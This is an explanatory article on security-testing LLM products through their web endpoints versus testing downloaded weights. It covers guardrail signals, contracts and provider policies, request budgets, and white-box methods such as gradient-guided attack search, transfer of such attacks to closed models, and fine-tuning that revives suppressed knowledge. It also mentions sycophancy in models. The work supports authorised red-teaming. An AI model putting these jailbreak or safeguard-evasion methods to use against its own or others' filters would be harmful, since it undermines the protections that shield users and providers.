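# Black-box fuzzing of remote LLM endpoints in penetration tests, compared with testing a downloaded model

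## What a tester sees when the target is a web address

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue a piece of writing. Companies build LLMs into help-desk assistants, search tools and software agents. Most of these products run on remote servers, and the customer's software uses them by sending requests to a web address and receiving responses. When a company hires a security tester to find out what an attacker could make such a product do, it often provides roughly what a customer would get, a URL and a test account. The tester does not receive the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds.

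AblitaFuzzer is a small command-line tool for testing models that can be reached only through a web address. Its developer writes on Ready Tensor that most engagements are like this and that a downloadable target is rare. The case for the tool depends on that claim, which no survey backs. But Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) similarly reported in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside audits of leading AI systems had relied mainly on sending queries and reading the outputs.

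The *endpoint* is the web address and its credentials. The *target system* is everything that responds to requests sent to that address. The *target model* is the language model inside that system, and is one of several parts.

Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008), in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, define a *penetration test* as security testing in which assessors imitate real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. They add that most such tests look for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any single one. In an LLM product, for example, it may be a modest flaw that a stranger can get the model to ignore its instructions, but the flaw becomes serious if the model can also look up customer records. NIST, the US standards institute, collects several further definitions in its glossary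 entry *penetration testing*, and some of them mention that assessors work under specific constraints. For testers of a remote LLM, the main constraint is that they can reach the model only through its endpoint.

*Fuzzing* is the automated part of the work, in which a program sends many generated or altered inputs and checks the responses for signs of a fault. The name goes back to autumn 1988, when, according to Barton Miller's *Foreword for Fuzz Testing Book* (UW-Madison), a thunderstorm in Madison, Wisconsin, put noise on his phone line and the stray characters crashed ordinary Unix programs. Miller made the problem a class project, and *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) reported that random characters crashed or hung between a quarter and a third of the utilities on the systems tested. *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Wilson,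 2021) reported that a repeat some thirty years later still crashed or hung 12% of the utilities on Linux, 15% on macOS and 19% on FreeBSD.

Crashes suited this kind of testing because testers could detect them without knowing the correct output. When a Unix program crashed, it left a core file (a dump of its memory), and a short script could check for that file.

### The path of one request

Suppose the client is an online shop, and the tester sends its assistant a question about a late parcel.

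The server first checks the credentials. A failure shows up as an HTTP status code, the three-digit number in every web response. On OpenAI's interface, 401 means that the key is wrong, the account belongs to no organisation, or the request came from an IP address missing from the customer's allowlist. A 403 means the request came from an unsupported country. The server sends these codes before a model reads the request, so the tester learns nothing about the model from them.

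A gateway, the software that receives traffic and passes it on, then counts the request against limits on volume and spending. A request over a limit usually returns a 429 code, which is a poor guide to where the limit is. At OpenAI, a 429 can mean a temporary rate limit, an empty prepaid balance or a spending cap, and the tester has to read the error details to find out which. An application built on a model can make the source harder to identify. eCourtDate's *Rate limits*, written for a chatbot service, lists a single error code for the service's own limit, a limit at the underlying language model and a brief fault in the limiter itself. Response headers, the lines of technical information sent with a response, sometimes identify the source. *Headers and Error Codes*, the reference for a gateway named AISIX, lists rate-limit headers that appear only when AISIX's own limiter refused the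 request.

OpenAI's response headers include a request ID, the processing time in milliseconds, and the remaining allowance of requests and tokens. Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write, and providers usually bill by them. A tester sees these headers only if the shop's application passes them on.

The prompt next reaches the input *guardrail*, a filter outside the model that inspects the text and can stop it. Providers signal such a stop in different ways. According to Microsoft's developer documentation, Azure OpenAI, its hosted service for OpenAI's models, returns 400 Bad Request when it rates a prompt unsafe. Other Microsoft guidance mentions a second form, in which a response arrives with "content_filter" as the reason it finished. With Anthropic's newer models, according to the company's *Refusals and fallback*, a request that a safety classifier stops at the outset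 returns status 200, the code for success, with no text, a stop reason of "refusal" and the usual token counts. That label is awkward because the model may not have written anything. It is clearer to use *refusal* for a model that declines in its own words and *block* for a stop by a guardrail or gateway.

If the question passes, the application combines it with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the earlier turns of the conversation and often some retrieved documents, which here might include the shop's delivery policy. The tester can't see this added text unless the application returns it, and otherwise has to infer it. An answer that quotes the delivery policy suggests that the policy was in the input. An input token count far above the length of the question suggests hidden text but doesn't show what it contains. A slow response is weaker evidence, because a busy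 server could cause it as easily as a document search.

The target model then writes its answer token by token. The tester sees the text and the delay, and often the number of output tokens and a stop reason. If the model has tools, it may first output a call to one, such as an order lookup or a refund, which the application runs before the model continues from the result. Some endpoints return a record of these calls. If an endpoint returns only the finished text, the best evidence of a tool call is its effect, such as a refund in the test account. Text saying that a refund was issued is weak evidence, since models also write this when no tool has run.

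Last, an output guardrail may stop the answer before any of it is sent or partway through. Many endpoints stream text as the model produces it, so the tester can receive two sentences before the guardrail blocks the rest. Anthropic advises developers to discard such partial output, but a tester should keep it because a user would have received it too.

A developer can set Anthropic's service to have another model answer a blocked request. The provider's response names the model that answered, and on a streamed request the wait for the first text includes the time spent on the failed attempt. For about an hour, later turns of the same conversation may go straight to the substitute. If the application under test drops the model's name, the tester may mistake answers from two models for the behaviour of one. Test tools also use their own labels. For example, the evaluation software of UK AISI,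 the British government's AI Security Institute, records Anthropic's "refusal" as "content_filter".

Many layers produce overlapping signals, which helps explain why Casper and colleagues count the inability to study input and output filters separately among the basic limits of testing from outside.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Their terms for access describe how much of the model's internals the tester can see. With *black-box access*, the tester writes inputs and reads outputs, as in the question about the parcel. *Grey-box access* adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each token. *White-box access* adds the weights, the activations (the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer) and the gradients (which measure how small changes would shift the output). Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on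 their own machine has white-box access to that model and can use techniques that no endpoint allows.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing the car and also inspecting every component. They view black-box testing more favorably than Casper and colleagues do. They argue that black-box evidence definitely describes the system being examined, whereas training data or a description of the training procedure leaves open how the finished system behaves. They conclude that auditors should have at least black-box access, though they concede that it won't be enough in every context. Their argument is especially strong for penetration tests, because the client wants to know about the system that attackers can reach.

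Penetration testers used the terms "black box", "gray box" and "white box" before LLMs arrived, and they mean something different by them than AI researchers do. Scarfone and colleagues reserve white box for analysis of an application's source code, black box for tests without the code, and gray box for a mixture. In IEEE's *Penetration Testing*, a tester who receives a low-privilege user account is doing gray-box testing. So testing a URL with a test account is gray-box to many security firms but black-box to AI researchers, since the account reveals nothing about the model's internals. Vassilev's slides on attacks against machine learning list what attackers can do, such as query the system or control its source code, separately from what they know. A contract that promises "gray-box testing" of an LLM product should specify which inside information the tester will get.

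### Why there is no crash to look for

Miller's students could repeat a failure because their program saved its random characters to a file and accepted a seed, a starting number that makes a random generator produce the same sequence again. A language model, however, usually picks each token by a weighted random draw, so the same test input may bring a refusal now and a full answer a minute later. An input that succeeds as an attack once in twenty tries will look harmless on most single tries. The response may also change because the application retrieved a different document or a substitute model answered, and from outside these changes can look the same as the effects of a random draw.

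The missing failure signal is the harder problem. Miller and colleagues sorted every run into crash, hang or success. Success meant only that the program had ended normally, and they said they did not specify whether its output was correct. Under the rule in UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, a program can ignore its input, quietly exit and still pass. Nearly everything an LLM tester is looking for would count as a success. If the shop's assistant gives out another customer's address, the answer arrives with status 200, in good English and on time, just as a correct answer about a parcel would.

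Sorting results by status code can reverse their meaning, because a 400 from Azure's content filter shows that a defence worked, while a leak may arrive in a 200. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* similarly warns developers that monitoring only error rates will miss classifier blocks, which are returned as successful responses. The same page distinguishes these blocks from 400 errors for input that fails validation and from refusals in the model's own words, which are ordinary text. A tool that counts only errors would therefore miss both the classifier blocks and the model's own refusals, and could mistake a validation error for a fault.

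A *judge*, which may be a rule, a classifier, another model or a person, therefore has to read the text and decide whether an attack succeeded. Even AblitaFuzzer's developer, who promotes automation as a first pass, tells users to expect a mixture of programmatic and manual analysis. Relying on a judge also means that the tester loses something the Wisconsin group valued, a single simple criterion for comparing results across applications and vendors. Success rates for two assistants are comparable only if they were judged in comparable ways.

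A malformed request can still crash the server that runs the shop's application, so timeouts and server errors belong in the log. They should be read as cautiously as everything else in it, because a 503 from OpenAI can mean only that the model is temporarily overloaded.

### The model, the served model and the application

In test reports, "the model" is often used for three different things. A *model* is a set of weights and the design for computing with them. A *served model* is those weights as a provider offers them over a network, behind the provider's limits and filters and perhaps with a backup model. An *application* is the software the client has built on the served model, with its own system prompt, documents, tools and user accounts, and sometimes a second set of filters. AblitaFuzzer's developer conflates these when describing the filtering and guardrails that a "target LLM"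 is using, since those filters may be entirely outside the LLM.

The distinction determines who can repair a fault. If the shop's assistant reveals another customer's order, the cause may be an order lookup that accepts any order number from any account. The shop has to fix that in its own code, since a better-behaved model would not fix it. If the provider's classifier lets through a request it should have stopped, the shop can complain or add its own filter, but it cannot repair the classifier. A weakness in the weights is present wherever those weights are used, although another provider's filters may hide it.

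In an endpoint test, the tester observes the application as a whole, so the evidence usually doesn't support the statement "The model refused 40 of 50 test inputs." The tester can say that the application gave no harmful answer to 40 of the 50 inputs, and can name the layer responsible only where a stop reason, an error message or the client's own logs identify it.

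## Agreeing permission, scope and limits before testing

The *rules of engagement* are the written agreement on what a tester may attack, how, when and from which accounts. NIST describes them as an assessment plan that also authorises activities the organisation normally forbids, such as attempts to compromise a system. AblitaFuzzer's developer tells users to get written permission before testing. For an LLM product, the client's permission may not be enough, because the client seldom owns everything that responds at the endpoint.

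Under NIST's guidance, the plan should set out what is in scope, who may do the testing, what the practical arrangements are, how to handle sensitive data, and what to do if something goes wrong. NIST wrote this guidance in 2008 for computer networks. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has since added points specific to generative AI. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers red teaming, which means testing a system by acting as its attacker. The guide sorts the rules into operational guidelines (approved tools, emergency procedures), safety controls (data handling, rollback, permission from stakeholders) and ethical boundaries (sensitive topics, restrictions on content). It offers these as headings without sample clauses, so the tester and client have to write the terms themselves.

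OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* project page lists a newer *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to it, the manual divides an engagement into eight phases and puts the rules of engagement in the first. The manual was still open for public comment in July 2026, so a contract that refers to it should name the version.

### Who owns each layer

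In an invented example, a travel company runs a hotel-booking assistant that answers guests' questions, searches for rooms, and makes or cancels bookings. The company hires a tester and supplies a URL and two guest accounts filled with fictional data. The tester can use the two accounts to check, without accessing real guests' records, whether one guest can read another's booking.

The travel company wrote the application and the system prompt. It rents the model through a cloud company, which also runs a content filter. Bookings go to another firm's reservation system, which sends confirmation emails to hotels.

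| Layer | Who controls it | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Application, system prompt, guest accounts | Travel company | Signed rules of engagement |
| Served model and its safety classifiers | Model provider | A check of the usage policy, and written approval where the policy requires it |
| Hosting and content filter | Cloud company | A check of its security-testing policy |
| Reservation system | Outside booking firm | That firm's written consent, or a test version |
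| Real hotels and guests | Themselves | A guarantee that no test action reaches them |

The table follows NIST's advice that when part of a system runs on someone else's network, the network's owner usually has to consent in writing too. NIST gives the same advice for systems shared by several organisations, as most rented models are. If a provider consents through a published policy, the tester should save a dated copy, since providers revise these policies.

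NIST also recommends an exclusion list that identifies off-limits systems by IP address and preferably by name, and gives the example of a payroll database too important to risk. Such a list works when the tester chooses which machine to attack. In the hotel test, the tester sends text to one address and the model selects which tools to call, so a harmless-looking input could cancel a booking. A tester's promise not to use the cancellation tool therefore offers little protection. The travel company has to disable the tool for the test accounts or connect it to a dummy system.

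### Why the client's consent may not bind the model provider

The travel company can permit attacks on its own software, but it cannot waive the terms on which it rents the model.

The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that takes effect on 20 November 2026 bars customers from using the company's services for "unsolicited safety testing" or for "circumventing our safeguards". It does not define "unsolicited". However, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers red-team their own applications, and suggests checking whether someone can redirect them by *prompt injection*, text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's.

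The two documents are compatible if the prohibition is mainly about OpenAI's own safeguards. On that reading, OpenAI would welcome a test of whether the hotel assistant reveals another guest's booking, but would object to hundreds of attempts to get weapons instructions past its filters. Many test inputs fall between these two cases, and the tester should not assume the more convenient reading. OpenAI can grant exceptions case by case. These may require written terms and apply only to the approved partner, use and conditions, so an exception in the travel company's name might not cover the testing firm.

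Anthropic defines more precisely who must follow its rules. Its *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider and end users of products built on Claude. If the hotel assistant ran on Claude, Anthropic would count the tester as a user even though the tester had signed nothing with the company. Lawyers would need to assess whether a court would enforce that, but Anthropic can cut off access without going to court.

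Two parts of that policy matter to a penetration tester, and they require permission from different parties. The part on computer systems allows security testing authorised by the system's owner, so the travel company can approve a search for flaws in its booking lookup. The part on platform abuse forbids intentionally bypassing the guardrails in Anthropic's products, including by *jailbreaking* (getting a model past its own restrictions) or prompt injection to produce harmful outputs, unless Anthropic has authorised it beforehand. A fuzzing run often does both kinds of testing, sometimes in a single input. The client can authorise only the first kind, because the part on platform abuse has no exception for system owners.

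If the tester gets this wrong, the client carries most of the risk, because requests from the hotel assistant reach the provider under the travel company's credentials. Anthropic's response to a suspected violation can range from a warning, through throttling, to ending access, and a suspended account would leave paying guests without the assistant. One blocked test input is no cause for alarm, though, because Anthropic says a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

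A *safety identifier* is an optional string that an application attaches to each OpenAI API request to show which end user sent it. It reduces the chance that one user's misuse disrupts access for the whole organisation, and it lets the client trace test traffic afterwards. An application that uses these identifiers should give each test account its own. If the provider still suspends access, testing has to stop until the provider and the client agree on how to proceed. Anthropic's policy forbids using another account to get around a ban.

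Renting a model through AWS, Microsoft or Google adds a second set of terms. The tester should check whether the cloud company's current security testing policy covers hosted AI services as well as ordinary servers, and whether it requires advance notice. Permission to probe a virtual machine may not extend to a model that other customers share.

For researchers who test models without a client, the important protection is a *safe harbour*, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and follow stated rules. A hired tester relying on one should check whether it covers paid work, covers the model's behaviour as well as software bugs, and protects accounts as well as people. A promise from the model provider does not bind the cloud company or a prosecutor. An invitation to report flaws offers even less protection. OpenAI asks people to submit safety and security issues through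 its disclosure programme, but that does not necessarily give them permission to look for flaws. For a commercial engagement, getting written approval for the planned tests is safer than relying on a general promise to cover them.

The tester may need further approval to use a commercial model as a tool, for instance to write test inputs. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) loosens the cyber safeguards on some Claude models for verified security professionals. Penetration testing firms apply for its "Red Team Access" tier, which initially covers only security work on their own organisation. They need a second approval to work for clients. Anthropic aims to complete the first review in two weeks, although high demand is causing delays, and the second in about one week. A firm that applies after signing the contract may therefore miss its test dates.

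The Usage Policy still applies in full under the programme. A firm allowed to use Claude in a penetration test may not, on that basis, jailbreak the Claude model inside a client's product. Enrolled organisations must also accept that Anthropic retains data, except for some customers' internal work. The client should know this before any of its guests' data passes through the tester's tools.

### Why the tester rarely gets the weights

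A company that buys a penetration test may be unable or unwilling to give the testers the model's weights. If it rents the model, it has no copy to give. If it holds the weights under a licence, the licence may forbid passing them to contractors. If it trained the model itself, the weights may be its most valuable secret, and a copy on a consultant's laptop could be stolen.

The tester also cannot freely build a substitute by training another model on the target system's responses. Anthropic requires prior authorisation for using outputs to train an AI model. OpenAI forbids using outputs to train models intended as alternatives to its own. This ban includes labels, scores and rankings used as training feedback, even when the outputs came from an evaluation. OpenAI does allow the use of its models in evaluation and benchmarking. A tester can therefore analyse the logs of a run, but should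 get advice before using them to fine-tune a generator model or an imitation of the target model.

The exception is an application built on a public open-weight model. The tester can download the weights and needs only the model's exact name and version from the client. This is a small disclosure, so the tester should ask for it even in an engagement that is otherwise black-box. The client should also say whether it has fine-tuned the model, because the deployed model would then differ from the public one. The tester still needs permission to test the endpoint.

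### What the scope should contain

For AI systems that can take actions, OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends setting minimum coverage in advance: which layers to test, how deeply and with how many inputs. It also recommends reporting the threat categories that nobody tested. Reporting them keeps a client from assuming that a threat missing from the findings isn't a problem. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* of November 2025 covers four layers, which Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* lists as application, model, data and infrastructure. The hotel test mostly exercises the application and model together, reaches data only where the assistant retrieves it, and reveals almost nothing about the infrastructure. The scope should state these limits before testing begins.

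A buyer should also ask how much of the engagement will be automated. TrustedSec's *Large Language Model (LLM) Assessment* describes the US security firm's service as mainly manual and focused on how the model interacts with web applications and APIs. In an engagement like this, fuzzing takes up only part of the paid time, and the contract should reserve enough of the rest for people to investigate the results.

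TrustedSec's list of tests includes attempts to put malicious data into a model's training or retraining. These attempts need separate explicit permission because their effects can outlast the engagement. Load testing also needs separate explicit permission. OWASP's 2025 guide includes stress tests and rate-limit checks, but against a rented model they could slow the service for real guests and breach the provider's terms. The hotel rules exclude both training-data attacks and load testing.

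NIST asks that prohibitions leave no room for interpretation. "No harmful content" is too vague, because part of the tester's job is to check whether the assistant will produce some. The rules should list the categories of harmful content that the tester may request and those that are always off-limits. Sexual material involving children belongs in the second list, and testers don't need to request it to test a hotel assistant. Possessing it is a crime in many countries even if a contract permits it, and OpenAI and Anthropic both report it to outside authorities.

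Both sides should also agree not to change the target system during the run. NIST warns that administrators sometimes tighten settings just before an assessment and loosen them afterwards, and that they may want to fix each weakness as soon as they hear of it. If the travel company edits the system prompt between the two test sessions, the two sets of results will come from different systems. If an urgent flaw needs an immediate fix, the tester should record the time of the change and report the results from before and after it separately.

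### Working conditions on the client's side

A client may not allow the tools a tester has prepared. Geoff Walton of TrustedSec described this problem in *LLMHaxor Update* (September 2026). Most LLM testing tools need a lot of supporting software, so testers keep them in a container or virtual machine that they copy for each engagement. This plan fails when the client requires all testing to be done from its own virtual desktop or a machine it supplies. There may be no internet access, and company policy or disclosure rules may forbid tools that send data elsewhere.

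Walton had a reason to stress these obstacles because he was announcing an update to his own tool, LLMHaxor, which runs inside a user's home directory without special permissions. He doesn't say how often they occur, but he reports repeatedly running into them during engagements, and each can stop a test on its first morning.

Without internet access, the tester cannot use a commercial model to write inputs or judge responses. Walton's workaround is a small language model that runs on the machine's CPU, though he also wants to find interesting responses without waiting long for such models. A client that insists on a desktop without internet access should expect a smaller test or more hours of testers reading responses themselves. It should approve the tools beforehand and supply a machine that can run them.

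Credentials also cause trouble. Walton mentions maintaining sessions, obtaining access tokens (temporary credentials, not the tokens a model reads) and detecting when they expire. If the hotel assistant's access tokens last an hour, a six-hour session needs six of them. A tool that fails to detect an expired one will get login errors for the rest of the session. The rules should cover how the tester renews access and whom to call if renewal fails.

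Under NIST's guidance, a tester who installs tools on a client's machine should remove the tools and the files they created when the test ends. For an LLM test, those files include every logged response, so the tester has to move the evidence to agreed storage first.

### Side effects on a live product

NIST recommends considering a non-production copy of the system when a test could interrupt service or expose personal data, but it adds that the two environments usually differ, so testers who use the copy can miss vulnerabilities. In an LLM application, the differences could include the model version, filter thresholds, documents and tool permissions. The hotel test therefore uses the production assistant with its guest-facing settings, but connects it to a dummy reservation system. This lets the tester check, without affecting real bookings, whether the model tries to cancel another guest's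 booking.

The dummy system is essential because the assistant's actions affect other people. A real booking would hold a room that a hotel could have sold, and a confirmation email could carry the tester's attack text into the hotel's inbox, where another company's AI assistant might read it. Refunds and text messages can cause similar harm. Before the run, the client should list every tool the assistant can call and confirm where each call will go. With a dummy system, however, testers cannot find out whether the real reservation system would have rejected the cancellation.

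Testing can also cut off service to guests if it shares an account at the model provider with guest traffic and uses up the account's budget or rate allowance. A separate project with its own spending cap avoids this, provided the client gives it the same model and filter settings.

The run will also set off alerts. NIST advises recording the IP addresses that the tests will come from, so that staff can distinguish them from a real attack, and allows monitoring systems to ignore those addresses where this suits the goals of the test. With an LLM application, the client should silence only the alerts. If the guardrail also stops blocking requests from the tester's address, the results won't reflect the defenses an attacker would face. Some clients don't tell their staff about the test because they want to find out whether staff notice the attack. Someone senior still has to know, or the company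 may report a breach that never happened.

Finally, thousands of test conversations will end up in the product's logs, where they can distort figures on what guests ask for and how often the assistant fails. If the company picks training examples from those logs, attack text could end up in the next model's training data. Dedicated test accounts make the conversations easy to filter out. If the assistant has a memory feature, text saved from one test input can alter the response to the next, so the client should turn memory off for the test accounts or let the tester reset it, unless memory is in scope.

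### Incidents and stored output

The rules should define an *incident* clearly enough for a tired person to apply the definition. NIST asks for a definition, primary and alternate contacts on both sides, and instructions on when to stop and who may authorise a restart. In the hotel test, an incident occurs if a real guest's data appears in a response, a test action reaches a real hotel or payment card, the provider sends a warning, guests start to see errors, or the tester finds signs of another intruder. The tester then stops the tool and telephones the named contact, who must be on duty for the whole session and able to revoke the test credentials. NIST notes that organisations often suspend only the tests on the systems involved, but here all testing stops because every request goes through one endpoint.

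Storing test logs creates a conflict between good evidence and privacy. A tester needs the full text of each response to recheck a judge's verdict later, and NIST recommends a detailed record of every test, including its time, type, tool, commands and source address. But the same log may contain instructions for something dangerous or a stranger's home address. Under the hotel rules, the tester keeps full responses by default. If a response contains real personal data, the tester keeps only what is needed to prove the flaw, masks the rest, and does not repeat the attack to collect more examples.

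NIST's list of data-handling questions covers storage during and after the test, transmission, and removal. Transmission needs particular attention because an automated judge running on another company's model sends every response to that company. The rules should name any such service, say who may open the harmful material, require encryption, and set a deletion date.

### Setting the request budget

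To leave capacity for guests, the travel company allows 10 requests a minute in two six-hour windows on consecutive nights, for a total of 7,200 requests. Each message to the endpoint counts as one request, including retries, so a scripted conversation of five messages uses at least five. The two sides should also agree on how many requests may be open at once. At 10 a minute, a new request starts every six seconds, so if the assistant takes nine seconds to respond, the tool has to overlap requests to keep pace.

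Each request averages 1,500 input tokens, including the hidden system prompt and retrieved text, and 400 output tokens. The invented prices are $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. One request costs

1,500 × $4/1,000,000 + 400 × $20/1,000,000 = $0.006 + $0.008 = $0.014.

All 7,200 requests cost $100.80. The tester divides them as follows.

| Purpose | Requests | Minutes | Cost |
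|---|---|---|---|
| Control inputs, to check that the tool and assistant work | 200 | 20 | $2.80 |
| Broad pass: 600 test inputs, 5 times each | 3,000 | 300 | $42.00 |
| Adaptive tests that build on earlier responses | 2,000 | 200 | $28.00 |
| Confirmation of apparent successes | 1,000 | 100 | $14.00 |
| Reserve | 1,000 | 100 | $14.00 |
| Total | 7,200 | 720 | $100.80 |

The two test windows fall on separate nights so that people can read the first night's results before the second begins. The first night covers the broad pass, half the control inputs and half the reserve, for a total of 3,600 requests. The second covers the adaptive tests, the confirmations and the other half of the control inputs and reserve, also 3,600 requests. The reserve is for replacing requests lost to expired credentials or outages and for following unexpected leads. Without it, those requests would have to come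 from the confirmations, and the report would rely on successes seen only once.

If the travel company set a spending cap of $500, that would cover about 35,700 requests at $0.014 each. Sending them would take nearly 60 hours at the permitted rate. The tester has only 12 hours, so a larger cap would not allow more test inputs. The client could allow more by granting a third night or a higher rate.

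The number of requests available is the permitted rate multiplied by the time, or the spending cap divided by the cost per request, whichever is smaller. For the hotel test, the two are equal at about 50 requests a minute. Above that rate, the $500 would run out before the second window closed.

Money can also become the tighter limit at the original 10 requests a minute if each request costs more. Suppose the assistant became an agent that called the model eight times for every guest message, with 10,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens per call. Each message would then cost about $0.38, and all 7,200 about $2,765. The $500 cap would cover roughly 1,300 messages, which the tool would send in a little over two hours. Long conversations also raise the cost per message, because the application usually resends the earlier turns with each new one. The tester should measure the cost of a few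 dozen control inputs before accepting a cap, and include the bill for any commercial generator model or judge, which the $100.80 figure excludes.

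## What weights allow and what only the endpoint shows

The hotel tester can send 7,200 requests over two nights. If the assistant runs on a public open-weight model and the travel company has named the exact version, the tester can download a copy and test it without that limit. A machine that runs 20 conversations at once and finishes each in ten seconds would complete 7,200 conversations in an hour. The tester can also measure and alter what happens inside the model. But the copy has no guest accounts, booking records or content filter, and the travel company mostly wants to know about those.

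### What a tester can do with the weights

Most applications show only the tokens that the model has drawn. With a local copy, the tester can also read the probability of every token the model could have chosen, and can calculate the chance of any particular output y, made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, after an input x:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Suppose a test input gives the model a 0.2% chance of starting a call to the cancellation tool. On the local copy, the tester can read that figure from one run. At the endpoint, a 95% chance of seeing the call at least once takes 1,497 requests, the smallest n for which 1 − 0.998ⁿ reaches 0.95. That is a fifth of the budget for one input. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators should be given these probabilities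 because they reduce the variance of the results, so fewer samples are enough.

Weights help less when a harmful output can take many forms. A tester can compute the exact probability of one sentence that reveals a guest's address, but thousands of other sentences would reveal it too. Similarly, when a model writes out long reasoning before it acts, the chance of a tool call depends on that reasoning, which the tester still has to sample.

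A local copy also lets the tester repeat a test exactly. With the seed, software and settings fixed, the same input should produce the same output, so the tester can change one word and attribute any difference to that word. Some model providers also accept a seed, but that helps an endpoint tester only if the application passes it on. Even on the tester's own machine, rounding can vary with how the software groups requests, so running a few inputs twice is a useful check before relying on the seed.

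*Gradient-guided search* looks for inputs that make a chosen output likely. The tester picks an output the model should avoid and defines a loss, −log P(y | x), which falls as that output becomes more probable. With 20 tokens to vary and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 2 million ways to change a single token. One gradient calculation gives a rough estimate of how much each change would lower the loss, and the tester then runs the model on the most promising ones. Trying every change at the endpoint, at 10 requests a minute, would take about 139 days.

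Casper and colleagues note that white-box search works less smoothly on text than on images, because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed slightly. They also report that these searches often produce strings that look like nonsense to people, while many black-box methods produce ordinary sentences. A tester with only the endpoint would be unlikely to find the nonsense strings. As evidence, they cite several of the strongest attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which came from running a white-box search on an open model and sending the result to the closed one. Those models are now several generations old, so the example is weak evidence of how often the method works today.

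A tester reads activations, the model's intermediate values, to find out what information the model has extracted from its input. The tester records them for many inputs, then trains a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict some property of the input from them. Casper and colleagues give the example of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to pander to its users. An auditor who can only query the model has to look for pandering in its answers, but one who can read its activations can check whether a probe can tell from them if the user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If it can't, the model probably lacks the information it would need to tailor its answers to those views. In the hotel test, a probe might show whether the model represents a guest's own instructions differently from instructions hidden in a hotel's description.

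A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information it finds, and it can fail just because it is too weak. The tester can also alter the activations while the model is running and see whether its behaviour changes. Casper and colleagues argue that some failures are easier to find this way than by searching for text inputs that cause them. But nobody can alter activations through the hotel's web address, so a failure found this way matters to the travel company only if ordinary text can cause it too.

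*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a small set of new examples, which changes the weights. Developers often train a model to stop giving out dangerous knowledge, but that training may suppress the knowledge without removing it. If the knowledge returns after fine-tuning on a few unrelated or lightly related examples, it had only been suppressed. This matters more for a model that anyone can download and retrain than for a hosted assistant whose attackers can only send messages.

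The following table adapts one by Casper and colleagues that matches techniques to levels of access. The last two rows are additions for product testing.

| Technique | Endpoint that returns text | Endpoint that also returns token probabilities | Local copy | Documents alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sets of test inputs, manual attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Automated search without gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
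| Trying attacks developed on another model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search guided by token probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gradient-guided search | No | No | Yes | No |
| Reading or altering activations | No | No | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning | No | No | Yes | No |
| Review of training data, methods or source code | No | No | No | Yes |
| Exact repetition with a fixed seed | Rarely | Rarely | Usually | No |
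| Tests of the deployed guardrails, tools and account permissions | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A client that won't release its weights can offer most of what the "Local copy" column allows. Casper and colleagues describe *de facto white-box access*, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and runs the tester's white-box methods there. Papers use the access labels less consistently than the table suggests. Casper and colleagues place fine-tuning beyond grey-box access, while Charnock and colleagues include it, so a contract should list the operations the tester may perform.

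### Arguments over testing from outside

Casper and colleagues think that an audit based only on queries cannot be rigorous, mainly because there are so many possible inputs. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) says there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. Testers therefore have to guess which inputs matter, and they tend to miss failures with unusual triggers.

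The guesses also shape the results. If the hotel tester writes all 600 test inputs in English, the success rate doesn't measure how well attacks in Turkish work. A developer who knows the test inputs in advance can fix those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Outside testers also have trouble diagnosing failures, because they see the components only in combination. Asking the assistant why it refused doesn't help much, because Casper and colleagues cite evidence that the explanations language models give for their decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning.

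Cen and Alur give more weight to the fact that queries yield evidence about the actual system. They also point out that queries keep working when the developer changes the design. If the travel company replaces its model, the tester can send the same inputs again, but a probe trained on the old model's activations would be useless.

Cen and Alur still call access to the weights strictly stronger than query access, since anyone who has the weights can also run queries and read probabilities. That ranking holds when the model is the whole system under test. The hotel assistant has other components, which a tester with the weights but no endpoint cannot query.

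How much access a client needs depends partly on whether it cares about average behaviour or the worst case. Cen and Alur write a requirement as a function g of a system f, and count the system as compliant if g(f) ≤ 0. Suppose the travel company wants the assistant to misstate cancellation terms in at most 2% of ordinary conversations. Then

g(f) = (share of conversations with misstated terms) − 0.02,

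and a tester can estimate the share by sending a representative sample of questions to the endpoint. Cen and Alur discuss New York City's law on bias in hiring software, which sets requirements of this averaged kind, and see no clear need for more than black-box access to check them. For a worst-case requirement,

g(f) = (greatest harm over all inputs a guest could send) − (harm the company will tolerate).

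Testing a sample of inputs, however large, gives only a lower bound on the greatest harm a model can do, as Che and colleagues stress. Most security questions are about the worst case, because that is what an attacker looks for, and Casper and colleagues' objection is strongest for these questions. White-box search is more likely to find a bad input, but a search that finds nothing still gives only a lower bound.

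### What a test of the local copy misses

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *abstraction error* for evaluating one component in isolation and treating the result as if it applied to the whole system. A local test of the hotel assistant's model could make the product look more or less dangerous than it is.

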